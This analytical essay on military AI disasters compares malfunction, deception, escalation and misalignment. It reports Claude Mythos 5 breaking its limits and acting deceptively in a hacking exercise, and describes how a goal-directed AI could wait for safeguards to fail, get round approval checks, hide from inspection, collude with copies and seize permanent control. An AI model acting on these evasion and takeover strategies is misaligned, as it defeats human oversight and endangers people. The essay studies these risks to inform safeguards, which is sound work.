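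The measure is more useful for language models that give advice. One example is the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026. An investigator could give it the same question and sources 30 times. If it reported nuclear components every time, the investigator would next look for something misleading in the sources. If it did so only twice, the analyst was unlucky, and asking again would probably have exposed the error. Nobody has reported running this test. The finding on length suggests that repeating the question is most useful for long analyses, where a single answer is least reliable.

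AI agents that carry out long tasks are more worrying. A military hacking unit might well recreate the conditions of the July test: a capable model on the live internet, with its safeguards off and a target that resists the first attempts. Commanders would also value the persistence that led Mythos 5 to a stranger's software project. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they studied only cybersecurity exercises, so we don't know whether an agent planning air strikes or moving supplies would overreach in the same way.

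One of Mythos 5's errors was to treat a real person as a simulation, which would be especially dangerous in a military setting. Armed forces constantly rehearse with simulated enemies, often on the equipment they would use in a war, so an agent in control of weapons could mistake a real aircraft for a simulated one during an exercise. The opposite mistake occurred in November 1979, when NORAD's display showed a simulated attack as real.

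The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the models in Hägele and colleagues' experiments had little to gain by breaking a rule, while those in the hacking exercise could succeed by breaking one. Hägele and colleagues conclude from their own results that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favours finishing tasks caused Mythos 5's behaviour, though they have only indirect evidence. So far, purposeful failures seem to come mostly from models pursuing an assigned task too far, with much less evidence of models pursuing a separate aim of their own.

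In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. He did not base his objection on a risk that Claude would pursue its own goals. A system that breaks its limits to finish a job is also unreliable, so his wording could cover what Mythos 5 did five months later. But the offer of joint research to improve reliability suggests that he was thinking mainly of the technology's immaturity.

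## What a goal-directed system would add

Any unreliable AI system could misuse a weapon. Unlike a random fault, a goal-directed system could also choose when to act, interfere with the safeguards, conceal what it is doing, keep going after a first failure, and work with copies of itself. It could do these things whether it has an aim of its own or pursues an assigned task too far, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the July hacking exercise.

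CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, explains why errors caused by misalignment are more likely to compound. An imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some supplies and may correct itself, but a misaligned one keeps making choices that serve the same wrong objective and is more likely to counteract attempts to correct it.

### What a fault cannot do

The simplest difference is that a goal-directed system could choose when to act. A faulty air-defence computer may report a false target at any hour, usually when an alert crew with a working link to headquarters can question it. A system trying to get a missile fired could wait until the link failed during a change of shift. Dubber and Lazar describe a hypothetical cyber agent that a state has told to disrupt an election. The agent works out from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week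 before polling day, so it wipes the servers and backups the day before printing. The state chose that goal, but an agent with an unintended one could time its actions the same way.

A malfunction can disable a safeguard by accident, but a goal-directed system can search for a way round it. Suppose an AI agent that manages ammunition needs an officer's approval for any large shipment. If its goal depended on moving the ammunition, it could split the load into shipments too small to need approval. Getting round a safeguard does not always take much understanding. CNAS recounts an experiment in which people watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. A planning system could similarly learn which wording gets its plans approved, without any concept of deceiving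 a commander.

Concealment makes inspection less useful. A broken radar gives an inspector the same bad readings as its crew, but a misaligned system that recognised an inspection could behave well until it was over. In another experiment that CNAS describes, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave only in response to a trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the result shows that it can last, but not how often it arises by accident. Armed forces have an extra difficulty because they need models that withhold secrets from people without clearance. If an intelligence model left something out of a briefing, the officer reading it might not know whether the model was protecting a source or hiding evidence against its own plan.

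Blocking a malfunction usually stops it, at least until the same conditions return, but a goal-directed system may try another way to reach its goal. If a commander refused to bomb a bridge because civilians lived nearby, a planning agent with the goal of closing the road could resubmit the bridge as a missile site, or send the request to an allied headquarters. But every failed attempt gives people another chance to notice what the system is doing, so a system good at concealment would probably make few of them.

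Copies of a model could also help one another. If one copy proposes strikes and another reviews them, a shared defect might make the reviewer miss an error, but only where the defect happens to affect both jobs. If the copies shared a goal, the first could propose a strike that served that goal and the second could approve it. They might not need to communicate, since identical models with the same information would tend to reach the same conclusion.

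Coordination is still the least certain of the five. Copies that each pursue their own task too far may work against each other, and a reviewer rewarded for catching bad strikes would have reason to reject this strike. But the reviewer could be somewhat lenient even without a plan to coordinate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

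### Three safeguards and a system that waits

An example with purely illustrative numbers shows how much timing alone can matter. Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI system and a disastrous strike: a human reviewer, a program that checks targets, and a radio link for cancelling the order. Each is unavailable on 1% of occasions, independently of the others, and the system has 1,000 occasions a year to act. All three are unavailable at once on 0.01³ of occasions, or one in a million.

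First, suppose the system has no unintended goal, but a random fault makes it attempt the strike on 1 occasion in 1,000. The fault does harm only if it coincides with all three safeguards being down, so the chance of disaster in a year is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose the system would carry out the strike whenever it could succeed, and can tell when the safeguards are down. It does not need a fault to arise at the right moment, so the chance is

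1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand.

The risk from the system that waits is the risk from malfunction divided by the fault rate. If engineers made faults ten times rarer, the risk from malfunction would fall to one in ten million, but the risk from the system that waits would not change. That system would also give less warning, because its first attempt would be the one that succeeded. The faulty system would attempt the strike about once a year, and the safeguards would nearly always stop it, so engineers would have failures to study.

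Brown and Cox (2011) explain in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that analysts often mistakenly estimate risk by multiplying the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. This works for earthquakes, but an attacker's chance of success depends on how long the attacker will wait for a good opportunity. In one of their examples, an attacker has two plans, with a 30% and a 60% chance of working. An attacker who has to guess will always try the second and will fail 40% of the time. An attacker who can find out in advance whether each plan will work attacks only 72% of the time but never fails. The US National Academies similarly criticised an official 2006 bioterrorism assessment for modelling terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events.

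The risk rises quickly if the system can interfere with the safeguards as well as wait for them to fail. If it could switch off the target-checking program, only the reviewer and the radio link would have to fail at the same time, and the annual chance of disaster would be about 10%. If it could switch off the radio link too, only the reviewer would have to fail, and it would have about ten opportunities a year.

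The system that waits may be less dangerous than it looks, because the comparison assumes that it is certainly misaligned and that it always knows whether the safeguards are working. If the chance of misalignment were 1 in 1,000, the system would add a risk of one in a million, the same as the risk from malfunction. If it wrongly concluded that all three safeguards were down on 1 occasion in 10,000, about 99% of the openings it saw would be false, just as most alarms from an accurate missile detector are false when real attacks are rare. It would then probably expose itself on its first attempt.

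### When one fault disables everything

The low figure for malfunction assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that one fault in ten disables all three safeguards as well as setting off the strike. Faults still arise about once a year, so one like this arises about once in ten years. The chance of disaster in any one year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 10%.

| Illustrative case | Chance of disaster in a year |
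|---|---|
| Random fault, independent safeguards | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Misaligned system that waits, independent safeguards | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misaligned system that waits and can switch off one safeguard | About 10% |
| Random fault, with one in ten disabling all three safeguards | About 10% |

This partly supports both sides of the dispute. A one-in-a-million estimate that assumes safeguards fail together only by chance is no reassurance against a goal-directed system that can wait for an opportunity. But if a single cause can disable several safeguards at once, ordinary malfunction can be a hundred times more dangerous than a patient goal-directed system facing independent safeguards.

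That second comparison is between two differently built systems. In the badly built one, a patient opponent would be at least as likely as a random fault to get past the safeguards, and could be far more likely if the shared weakness affected only the safeguards. If a tenth of each safeguard's downtime were shared, all three would be down together about once a year on average. A random fault would still have to occur on that occasion, so the risk from malfunction would be about 1 in 1,000, while a system that waited would have about a 63% chance of finding an opening.

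One in ten is a plausible figure for similar equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They suggested attributing 11% to 20% of dangerous hidden failures in valves, detectors and similar devices to shared causes, at least double the 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. Their figures count failures that affected several devices of the same type, such as gas detectors, but not necessarily all of them. The figures probably overstate the risk of shared failure for a human reviewer, a program and a radio link, but could understate it for three copies of one model.

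### Copies and near-copies

Three copies of a model will tend to make the same mistake when they receive the same data, so a vote among them adds little protection. If one copy failed, a military might test the others and find that they worked. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns against relying on such tests, because working components can still share the cause of the failure.

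Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because developers train them on much of the same text. An NRC handbook describes a similar problem with machinery at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where in 1998 the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The pumps had similar parts despite their different drives.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much the wrong answers of 38 models overlapped on ten sets of questions. On their scale, 0 means two models share no more wrong answers than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum. They judged how similar two models were by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's, after correcting for the mix of characters. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167. The least similar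 averaged 0.086, which is about half as much overlap but still above chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If this holds, models may become less useful for checking one another as they improve.

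Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe the test closest to a weapon system in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They asked AI coding agents to write a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran a million random cases through the 48 versions that passed a first screening. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous rule of engagement could likewise mislead models from three companies at once.

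Having three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average would have been below one.

### Compared with a human infiltrator

A human enemy inside the system could do nearly everything that a misaligned system could. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide for nuclear sites from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that access, authority and knowledge let insiders pick the weakest target and the best time. They can also collude, tamper with safety equipment beforehand, falsify records, and steal material in amounts too small for instruments to detect. A hacker who had taken over a military AI system would have many of the same advantages. In the worked example, an infiltrator who could watch all three safeguards would have the same 1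 in 1,000 chance as the misaligned system.

Misalignment can emerge from training without any adversary's involvement, as CNAS points out. In that case, counter-intelligence officers would find no foreign contacts or payments, and better relations with a rival would not reduce the danger. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as insiders' motives, and recommends checking applicants' identities, work histories and trustworthiness. A misaligned model might have no motive or history that such checks could reveal.

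A misaligned system might also lack a human infiltrator's reasons for restraint. The IAEA expects nonviolent insiders to give up if they are likely to be identified. A misaligned system might hold back if discovery would defeat its goal, but it would have no career, freedom or home country to lose. A foreign agent may want to weaken an army without starting a nuclear war that would reach their own family, but the system's unintended goal might include no such limit.

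In other ways a misaligned model is easier to investigate than a spy. Investigators can run a copy of the model through the same crisis thousands of times, as researchers did when they replayed Mythos 5's attack. They can't do anything similar with a suspected spy. However, the replays are less informative if the model recognises them.

The biggest difference arises when there are many systems. Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards at nuclear sites may produce less security, partly because each guard is another potential traitor. Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force can also protect against a traitor, because it has enough people that nobody has to do a critical task alone. Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule.

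Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. A force of ten then has about a 10% chance of including at least one disloyal guard, but the chance that both guards in a given pair are disloyal is only 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a model has a 1% chance of having a dangerous goal, and that a military uses ten copies of it. The chance that any copy has the goal is still 1%, but if one has it, all ten do, so pairing them offers no protection. A hacker who found one flaw in the model could also turn all ten against the military, but misalignment could do this without anyone finding a flaw or giving an order.

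Replacing a misaligned model might not end the problem the way removing a spy normally does. CNAS warns that if the model helped write its successor's training data or test that successor, it could pass on its own tendencies.

### Whether military systems could do this

Much of this doesn't apply to the narrow systems that make up a large part of military AI. An image classifier cannot wait for a better moment or conspire with a copy of itself, so only the malfunction figures in the worked example apply to it, and the main danger is common-cause failure.

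The objection is weaker for language models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Centcom used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets at the start of the Iran war. Claude Mythos 5 was persistent and deceptive in the July hacking exercise, but it had internet access and weakened safeguards. A model that only drafts target lists has few ways to detect whether its reviewers are distracted or to switch anything off.

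Access may therefore be a bigger obstacle than ability. CNAS notes that organisations generally do not let planning systems execute decisions, and that they keep cyber tools in isolated environments under human oversight. It reports growing pressure to relax these restrictions as the systems improve. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent, but they thought the remaining difficulty was mostly in combining existing tools.

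A system could be dangerous without all five abilities. In the worked example, if it had an unintended goal, knowing when the safeguards were down would be enough to multiply the risk by 1,000. Designers may give it that knowledge. For example, a drone built to keep operating when its communications fail has to detect the failure, so it has the information it would need to tell when nobody can call it back.

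## How the answer changes with the size of the harm

Whether a military AI disaster requires misalignment depends on the outcome, because different outcomes require different things to go wrong. A drone that can tell when nobody can call it back could attack a friendly convoy, but it could not kill everyone on Earth. Major wars, nuclear exchanges and the permanent loss of human control fall between those extremes.

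### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues offer two scales for comparing such outcomes. Severity is how many people an event harms, and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, which involves both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping the process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to halting a row of falling dominoes, rather than standing the fallen ones back up.

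A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. It classifies an event that costs less than about $1.4 billion as a "deviation", using a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control exceeds that threshold, but people can still contain it, though perhaps at great cost. A war that an AI system escalated would usually fall into this category. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, and the review's main example is extinction.

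Measuring harm in dollars puts the boundaries in awkward places. If an AI system had caused the Minab strike, the 150 deaths would count as $1.5 billion of harm, just over the threshold, at $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators have used. Counting only the damage to the building would put the strike far below the threshold. At the top end, the scale is logarithmic and reaches 100 at $550 trillion, so a war that cost a tenth of that would score 93 and look almost as bad as extinction.

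A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, which puts all 12 scenarios on a straight line. They consider severity and persistence nearly equivalent in those scenarios, but the two can differ widely in military disasters. After a nuclear exchange, operators could switch off the warning system that caused it, but nobody could clear the smoke from the sky. An AI system that took power quietly might kill few people and still be impossible to remove. Misalignment matters most to how hard the AI system itself is to stop, because a system with a goal can resist. Smoke, famine and angry governments can prolong a disaster without any AI involvement.

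### From friendly fire to nuclear war

Friendly fire scores low on both scales. The Patriot batteries that hit friendly jets in 2003 had no goal of their own, and the Air Force ended the danger with an order. A misaligned system could do the same damage, but harm of this size doesn't require misalignment.

A major war is far more severe, and a single error is less likely to cause one by itself. A malfunction or a forged signal could start the fighting, but killing a million people with conventional weapons normally takes months, and rival governments would have to keep fighting after the mistake had come to light. Those governments could also start a war without any mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI will let militaries cause havoc without obviously crossing a red line on nuclear weapons, which would make it harder to know when to stop. A misaligned system would also need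 people to continue the war, unless it commanded a largely automated army.

A nuclear exchange would probably be worse than a conventional war, but a malfunction could cause it more directly. A leader who believed a false warning could order a launch within minutes, and the other side would then retaliate against a real attack. Safeguards have so far kept every false alarm from leading to a launch. An exchange could also start because of a convincing fake warning, or because two governments each correctly judged that the other was about to strike.

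Misalignment is a fourth route to a nuclear exchange, and it might produce a worse one than the other three. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) suggests that a country at war would more likely use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and the largest of the report's four scenarios involves 2,000 warheads. A misaligned system that pursued destruction for its own sake could fire every weapon it controlled and target the cities that would burn most.

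### How bad a nuclear winter would be

The severity of a nuclear exchange is very uncertain, mainly because of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a Stanford lecture, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon says he thinks explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, approaching the world's population.

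Other scientists expect much less harm. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) contrasts the work of two modelling teams. One estimates that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would kill over 2 billion people, and that one between the United States and Russia would kill over 5 billion. The other predicts less soot and milder effects. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that the two camps mostly agree about what soot would do once it was high in the atmosphere, but disagree about how much would get there. University scientists tend to expect a lot, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interests have shaped these doubts, though he accepts that the uncertainties are real.

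The National Academies committee largely avoided taking sides. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the detonations to the fires, smoke, climate, harvests and society, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) reports a new University of Exeter climate simulation in which the northern hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5 °C, with effects lasting around six years. This does not necessarily help settle the dispute, which is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, because the simulation starts with 5 million tonnes already there. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

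The smoke from a nuclear war would have the same effect whether a broken chip or a scheming AI had started the war. Because the size of that effect is uncertain, the death toll from a war started by an ordinary malfunction could be hundreds of millions or several billion, but the uncertainty doesn't change which causes could lead to a nuclear exchange.

### RAND's attempt to kill everyone

Even several billion deaths would not be extinction. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study led by Michael Vermeer, examined whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios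 involving nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that the nine nuclear states own, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. Burning the places with the most combustible material would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

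The other methods came closer. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably be deadlier, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The most effective method was to manufacture a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. However, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, the team found it unclear how AI would help with this.

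Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

He concludes that none of the team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". This is convincing for pure malfunction, because a malfunctioning system might launch missiles but would not then track down the survivors.

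The study is less informative about misalignment, because a system can have an objective to cause extinction without being misaligned. A system given that objective by a doomsday cult would be doing what its operators intended. A misaligned system might also cause extinction without aiming at it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe an AI system that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose, regardless of whether people survive. RAND's first requirement excludes that case, although it is one of the main reasons people worry about misalignment.

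### An AI system with unlimited time

Critics of the study reply that an AI system could take control first and would then have unlimited time to cause extinction by any method. Taking control might require killing few people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or roughly 1 in 8,000.

This reply makes RAND's list much easier to satisfy. A system already in control would have the physical systems it needed and no reason to hide, and it could have robots built to replace its human maintainers. It would still need a reason to kill people, or at least have no reason to spare them. It would also have to keep power. The Dutch example is less helpful on that point, because the occupation ended after five years, when countries that Germany had not conquered defeated it. An AI system that controlled the whole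 world would have no such enemies left, but it would have had to subdue far more than one small country.

Permanent loss of human control is therefore a separate outcome, though surveys tend to group it with extinction. In one survey cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". Stix and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of their scales as too uncertain. It would fit those scales poorly anyway. Its persistence would be rated at the maximum, but its severity might be rated quite low because people might remain alive and even prosperous.

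Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people could lose control through gradual delegation, with no acute disaster and no hostile AI. The loss becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of reversing it, which is unlikely without misalignment. Systems that did what their operators intended would hand authority back when told to. An arms race might keep governments from giving that order, because the first to return command to slower human officers could be at its rival's mercy. Both might then delay until no officers knew how to command, but they could still agree to retrain officers together. A misaligned system could sabotage that agreement, so misalignment is a much more plausible cause of permanent loss.

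### An accidental war, then a takeover

These outcomes can also lead to one another. Suppose a faulty warning system starts a limited nuclear war. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, Nick Ritchie argues that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and knock out water and power systems far from the explosions, overwhelming governments when people most needed them. Short of staff, the surviving officials might hand rationing and policing to AI systems without time to check how the systems behave. If one of those systems were misaligned, it could keep that authority permanently.

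This takeover needed both malfunction and misalignment, so it isn't useful to ask which one caused it. A government still working in peacetime might have caught the system, and the officials could have taken back their authority once they had recovered if the system had not been misaligned.

Some illustrative numbers show how this affects priorities. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 50 years is 5%, and the chance of a takeover by a misaligned system is 30% after such a war and 1% otherwise. The total chance of a takeover is

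0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 2.5%.

Preventing the war would cut the takeover risk to 1%, and preventing misalignment would cut it to zero. More than half of the risk would come from faulty warning systems, even though every takeover would require a misaligned AI.

The 30% is probably too high, because the AI system also has to survive the war. RAND's team expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down if a pandemic killed enough people, and a large nuclear war could destroy data centres and power stations. The takeover therefore requires a war that overwhelms governments but leaves the computers running. If the pessimists are right about nuclear winter, even a limited nuclear exchange might be too destructive.

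The same chain of events qualifies Vermeer's statement about accidents. The Sociable quotes his team's warning that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. An accident that could not cause extinction by itself could therefore still make it more likely.

### Which causes are enough

In the table, a cause is sufficient if it could produce the outcome without the other three, provided human checks also fail. A contributory cause could do so only in combination with another. The table covers only direct routes, but a war resulting from any of these causes could also contribute to extinction or permanent loss of control by weakening society first.

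| Outcome | Malfunction | Enemy deception | Escalation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly-fire disaster | Sufficient: Patriot did this in 2003 | Sufficient: an enemy can make a friend look hostile | Contributory: haste leaves less time to check | Sufficient: a system rewarded for kills may fire at doubtful targets |
| Major war | Contributory: starts a clash that rivals must expand | Contributory: can fake a provocation | Sufficient: rivals can drift into war without an error | Contributory, or sufficient with an automated army |
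| Nuclear exchange | Sufficient: a leader may believe a false warning | Sufficient: a leader may believe a faked attack | Sufficient: each side may fear being struck first | Sufficient: a system could mislead leaders on purpose |
| Extinction | Implausible: even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors | Implausible: a faked attack would lead to the same kind of war | Implausible: the fighting would end before everyone was dead | Sufficient, if the system can also act unaided and unstopped |
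| Permanent loss of human control | Implausible: a broken system does not defend its position | Contributory: an enemy could plant a lasting goal | Contributory: rivals may not dare to take authority back | Sufficient: a capable system could block every attempt to regain control |

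## Which safeguards work against which cause

A defence ministry has to choose its safeguards before it knows what will go wrong. The same measures don't work equally well against malfunction, enemy deception, escalation and misalignment, so it has to consider which cause is most likely. The table gives rough ratings for eight measures, assuming a military carries each one out well.

| Measure | Malfunction | Enemy deception | Escalation | Misalignment |
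|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authorisation | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Independent sensors | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Longer decision time | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Limits on what one system can command | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Authentication of orders | Weak | Strong against forged orders, weak otherwise | Weak | Partial |
| Testing before deployment | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak if the model recognises tests |
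| Hotlines and agreements | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Alignment training | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong if it works |

Limits on command and longer decision time help considerably with most causes, so a ministry could start with those and leave the dispute about misalignment for later. The cause matters more for the next choice, because better sensors and more testing are sensible purchases against malfunction but do much less against a misaligned language model. Human authorisation, which governments have promised most often, helps only a little with each cause.

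### People, sensors and time

Human authorisation requires a person to approve a strike before it happens. Military Times calls an approver with no other task "not a safeguard but a design failure". Such an approver loses concentration and, over time, the skills needed to supervise the system.

An attentive approver still depends on the system's reports. Shanahan (2026) warned in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* that the greatest AI risks to nuclear operations may come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe, rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. After interviews with 32 experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) raised a similar concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient when technology can undermine the information people rely on. Someone who sees only a system's summary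 cannot tell whether the system is broken, fooled or misaligned. In an escalating crisis the summary may be correct, and human approval then helps mainly by slowing the exchange down.

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, recommends clear human accountability, research to make these systems more reliable and secure, purchasing standards that cover reliability and monitoring, and better training for users. Reliability mainly addresses malfunction, security addresses deception, and monitoring would help most with misalignment. The memo also warns of unintended escalation, but all its recommendations concern one side's systems and staff.

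Independent sensors give the approver something to compare with the summary. They make false alarms caused by chance much rarer and force an enemy to prepare more than one deception. They can also expose a misaligned system, if their readings reach people by a route the system does not control. The people must be independent too. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that when everyone uses the same models, armies lose the differences in thinking that let people notice what a model has missed. Independent sensors do little to prevent escalation, because a second accurate sensor would only confirm that the rival really is mobilising.

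The nuclear meaning of "fail-safe" comes from an early method of giving commanders more time to decide. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 US Air Force memorandum saying that bombers on alert could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without specific instructions. Commanders could therefore protect the bombers without committing to an attack, and a bomber whose radio broke would not have attacked. By contrast, the Patriot launcher that fired on a nonexistent missile in 2003 was set to fire unless someone stopped it.

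Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so a government that relies on missiles gains time mainly by ensuring that enough of them would survive a first strike. Its leader can then wait for better information, which reduces the fear of surprise attack and the pressure to trust an alarm. The extra time helps less against a misaligned system, because people must suspect something before they can use it to investigate.

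### Torges's three groups

Stefan Torges is concerned that automation concentrates command in a few nodes. He borrows his remedies from nuclear forces, where a handful of people have long controlled overwhelming power, and sorts the remedies into integrity of command, containment and soundness of command.

Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Militaries protect it by authenticating orders cryptographically and hardening the systems that carry them. Typically, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text of the order, and the receiver rejects any order whose code does not match. This stops an enemy from forging or changing an order, and it can also catch some malfunctions. In June 1980, a faulty chip changed numbers in NORAD's warning messages. The receiving posts could have rejected those messages if NORAD had attached a code before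 the messages reached the chip. Authentication would not help with a spoofed radar. It would stop a misaligned system from giving orders beyond its authority, but it would accept any order the system was authorized to give.

Containment limits how much of the force any one system can control and avoids a vulnerability that all the systems share. Suppose a military divides 1,000 drones into 20 groups of 50, each with its own controller. A controller that is broken, hacked or misaligned can then misuse only 5% of the drones. But if all 20 controllers run the same model, one defect could affect all 1,000. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) similarly advises developers to check how a failure could spread between connected systems, including ones that do not use AI. Containment is weaker against escalation, because 50 drones are enough to start a clash that two governments then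 expand.

Soundness-of-command safeguards check the orders given at the top. A military can require more than one party to agree before it commits the force, or let subordinates refuse an order on narrow grounds such as legality. Torges expects militaries to have good reasons to adopt integrity and containment safeguards, which protect the commander's control. Adopting soundness safeguards usually requires the agreement of commanders, who often resist because the safeguards constrain them.

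Torges says that integrity and containment protect against outside compromise and misaligned systems. They do when the AI controls weapons, but much less when it advises. If a false warning persuades a president to launch, the order is genuine and passes every authentication check, and the president's authority extends to the whole force. The same is true if the warning came from an enemy's trick or a misaligned adviser. Only soundness of command could stop such an order. Commanders resist the safeguards that provide it, although these cover one of the most plausible routes from an AI error to a nuclear exchange.

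The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists the two-person rule, under which no single person has the operational ability to launch or detonate a weapon, as a standard fail-safe measure. The United States applies the rule to crews but resists applying it to the president, who decides alone whether to launch.

### Alignment training and the power to refuse

Alignment training is meant to give a system the goals its developers and operators intend. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, make alignment the first of five criteria that a military AI system should meet before deployment. For example, they say a loitering munition, which circles while it looks for a target, should respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and should not "creatively" seek targets outside its authorisation. They concede that complete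 assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, and that tight constraints may reduce performance.

Even perfect alignment training would do little about the other causes. A system with the right goal can still mistake the moon for an attack, or correctly report to its government that a rival is about to mobilise.

It is also unclear whether an aligned weapon should obey every order. If it does, it will carry out corrupt orders too. A system that refused suspicious orders would restore some of the protection that armies lose when machines replace soldiers. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight language models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the time, and the best refused more than 98%.

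These results are encouraging, but the requests were openly unlawful, and the paper warns that the refusals may not last under adversarial pressure or when a system works with little supervision. An order can also be disastrous without looking suspicious. US records listed the school at Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a system that checked the strike order against them would have had no reason to refuse.

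Letting a machine refuse orders also gives it discretion, and the machine may be misaligned. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that a well-designed AI teammate should recognise when following an order could cause harm, and then intervene. Its example of bad disobedience is HAL, the fictional spaceship computer that overrode its crew and endangered them. A commander in the middle of a battle might not be able to tell whether a machine overriding its instructions was trying to prevent harm or acting like HAL.

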